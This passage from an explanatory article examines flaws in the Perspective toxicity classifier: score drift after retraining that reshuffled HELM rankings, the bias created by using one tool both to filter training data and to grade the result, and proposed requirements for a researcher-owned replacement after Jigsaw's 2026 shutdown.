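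Many of the new scores were clearly better. The opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. Some inventive compound swear words that the old version had missed now scored high. The retraining was reasonable, but problems arose when people compared old scores with new ones without knowing that the detector had changed.

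HELM was open to this mistake because its organisers scored each model's texts when they added the model. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd in the ranking from least to most toxic.

The model made that jump because its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models scored in this range, so a small change in score moved a model past a dozen others. One Microsoft model kept its score and still dropped two places. The least toxic models hardly moved. The rescoring therefore casts more doubt on small differences in the middle of the ranking than on the contrast between its top and bottom.

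A larger error can occur when researchers copy old results into a new paper. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published output of UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic published only months before. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was the same. Anyone who compared a newly scored method with the published figure would have credited the new method with almost ten points of improvement that came from Jigsaw's update.

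Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' texts, the scores and the date of scoring, and to rescore older texts before comparing them with new ones. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest that the organisers score a fixed control set of texts each time they add a model, and rescore everything if the control set's scores have changed.

### When one tool filters and grades

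Some developers use Perspective to flag and remove text from a model's training data, then use it again to evaluate the finished model. The result will look better than it should, because Perspective misses the same kinds of text both times.

As an illustration, suppose that 1% of a model's texts contain crude insults and another 1% contain polite prejudice. The detector catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Filtering the training data removes those shares, and the retrained model's output changes in proportion:

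| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Crude insults | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Polite prejudice | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| True total | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Detector's flag rate (ignoring false alarms) | 1.0% | 0.18% |

The flag rate falls by 82%, but the true rate falls by only half. Most of what remains is the kind the detector misses.

If the filter mistakenly removes harmless posts in African American English or about gay people's lives, the model learns less about both, and a toxicity score does not measure that loss.

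Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers also used Perspective's scores to label datasets, trained new detectors on those datasets and then tested the detectors against Perspective. A detector that copied Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that these loops amplify errors across the whole field. The mechanism is plausible, but they acknowledge that they relied on qualitative evidence and the survey of papers, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by having people label the output of models trained with and without the filter. Switching to Detoxify would be a weaker check, since its developers trained it on Jigsaw's contest data and it probably shares some of the same faults.

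### The closure and the case for a common standard

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. From January 2027, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old texts, as Pozzobon and colleagues proposed for outdated results, or to add new models to rankings based on its scores.

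Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with the date of each query instead of a version number. Developers of a new detector can score the same texts and compare its results with Perspective's.

Perspective has faults, but it gave researchers a common measure. If every laboratory used its own detector, with false alarm rates anywhere from 2% to 10%, differences between the detectors could easily be larger than differences between the models. A shared detector removes that problem, though it can still raise more false alarms for one model's style than for another's. Perspective's low price also let researchers without much money run large studies.

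Perspective was also unusually open for a commercial service. Jigsaw published much of its training data, descriptions of its models, and tests that exposed their bias against gay people. Hartmann and colleagues point out that closed competitors have revealed much less, so the amount of criticism Perspective has received doesn't show that it was worse. In evaluations on real-world posts, Perspective detected hate speech badly, but better than detectors from academic research.

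Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to own whatever replaces it, and they set out ten requirements:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Releases with version numbers that researchers can cite and run again |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
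| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source code, no company in control, and no grading of models trained on the tool's own labels |
| Transparency | Model weights, training data and annotation rules open to auditors |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity worked out with the communities affected, with disagreements on record |
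| Accountability | Continuous outside audits, published along with the changes they lead to |
| Sustainability | Money from several institutions |

By their assessment, no existing classifier meets the first two together. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, has an address that always leads to the latest model, so its scores can change as Perspective's did. Guard models with published weights do better on versioning, but a user who rewrites the definition in the prompt in effect creates a new detector, and few people track these changes.

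Hartmann and colleagues derived the requirements from the failures of one tool. They have not built or evaluated a system that follows them, and they do not estimate the cost. Some of the requirements also conflict with each other. Scoring a comment in context requires information about the people involved, and publishing details about annotators makes them easier to identify. Both raise privacy problems that the paper does not resolve. Context should be easier to supply for chatbots, because an evaluator already has the user's message.

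A detector that never changes will miss new slurs and coded phrases, but updating it means researchers can't compare its scores over time. An organisation could run both versions, using the old one to measure change and the new one to describe current models. It would then have to maintain every version that a published result depends on, which is a long commitment for projects that are usually funded by short grants.
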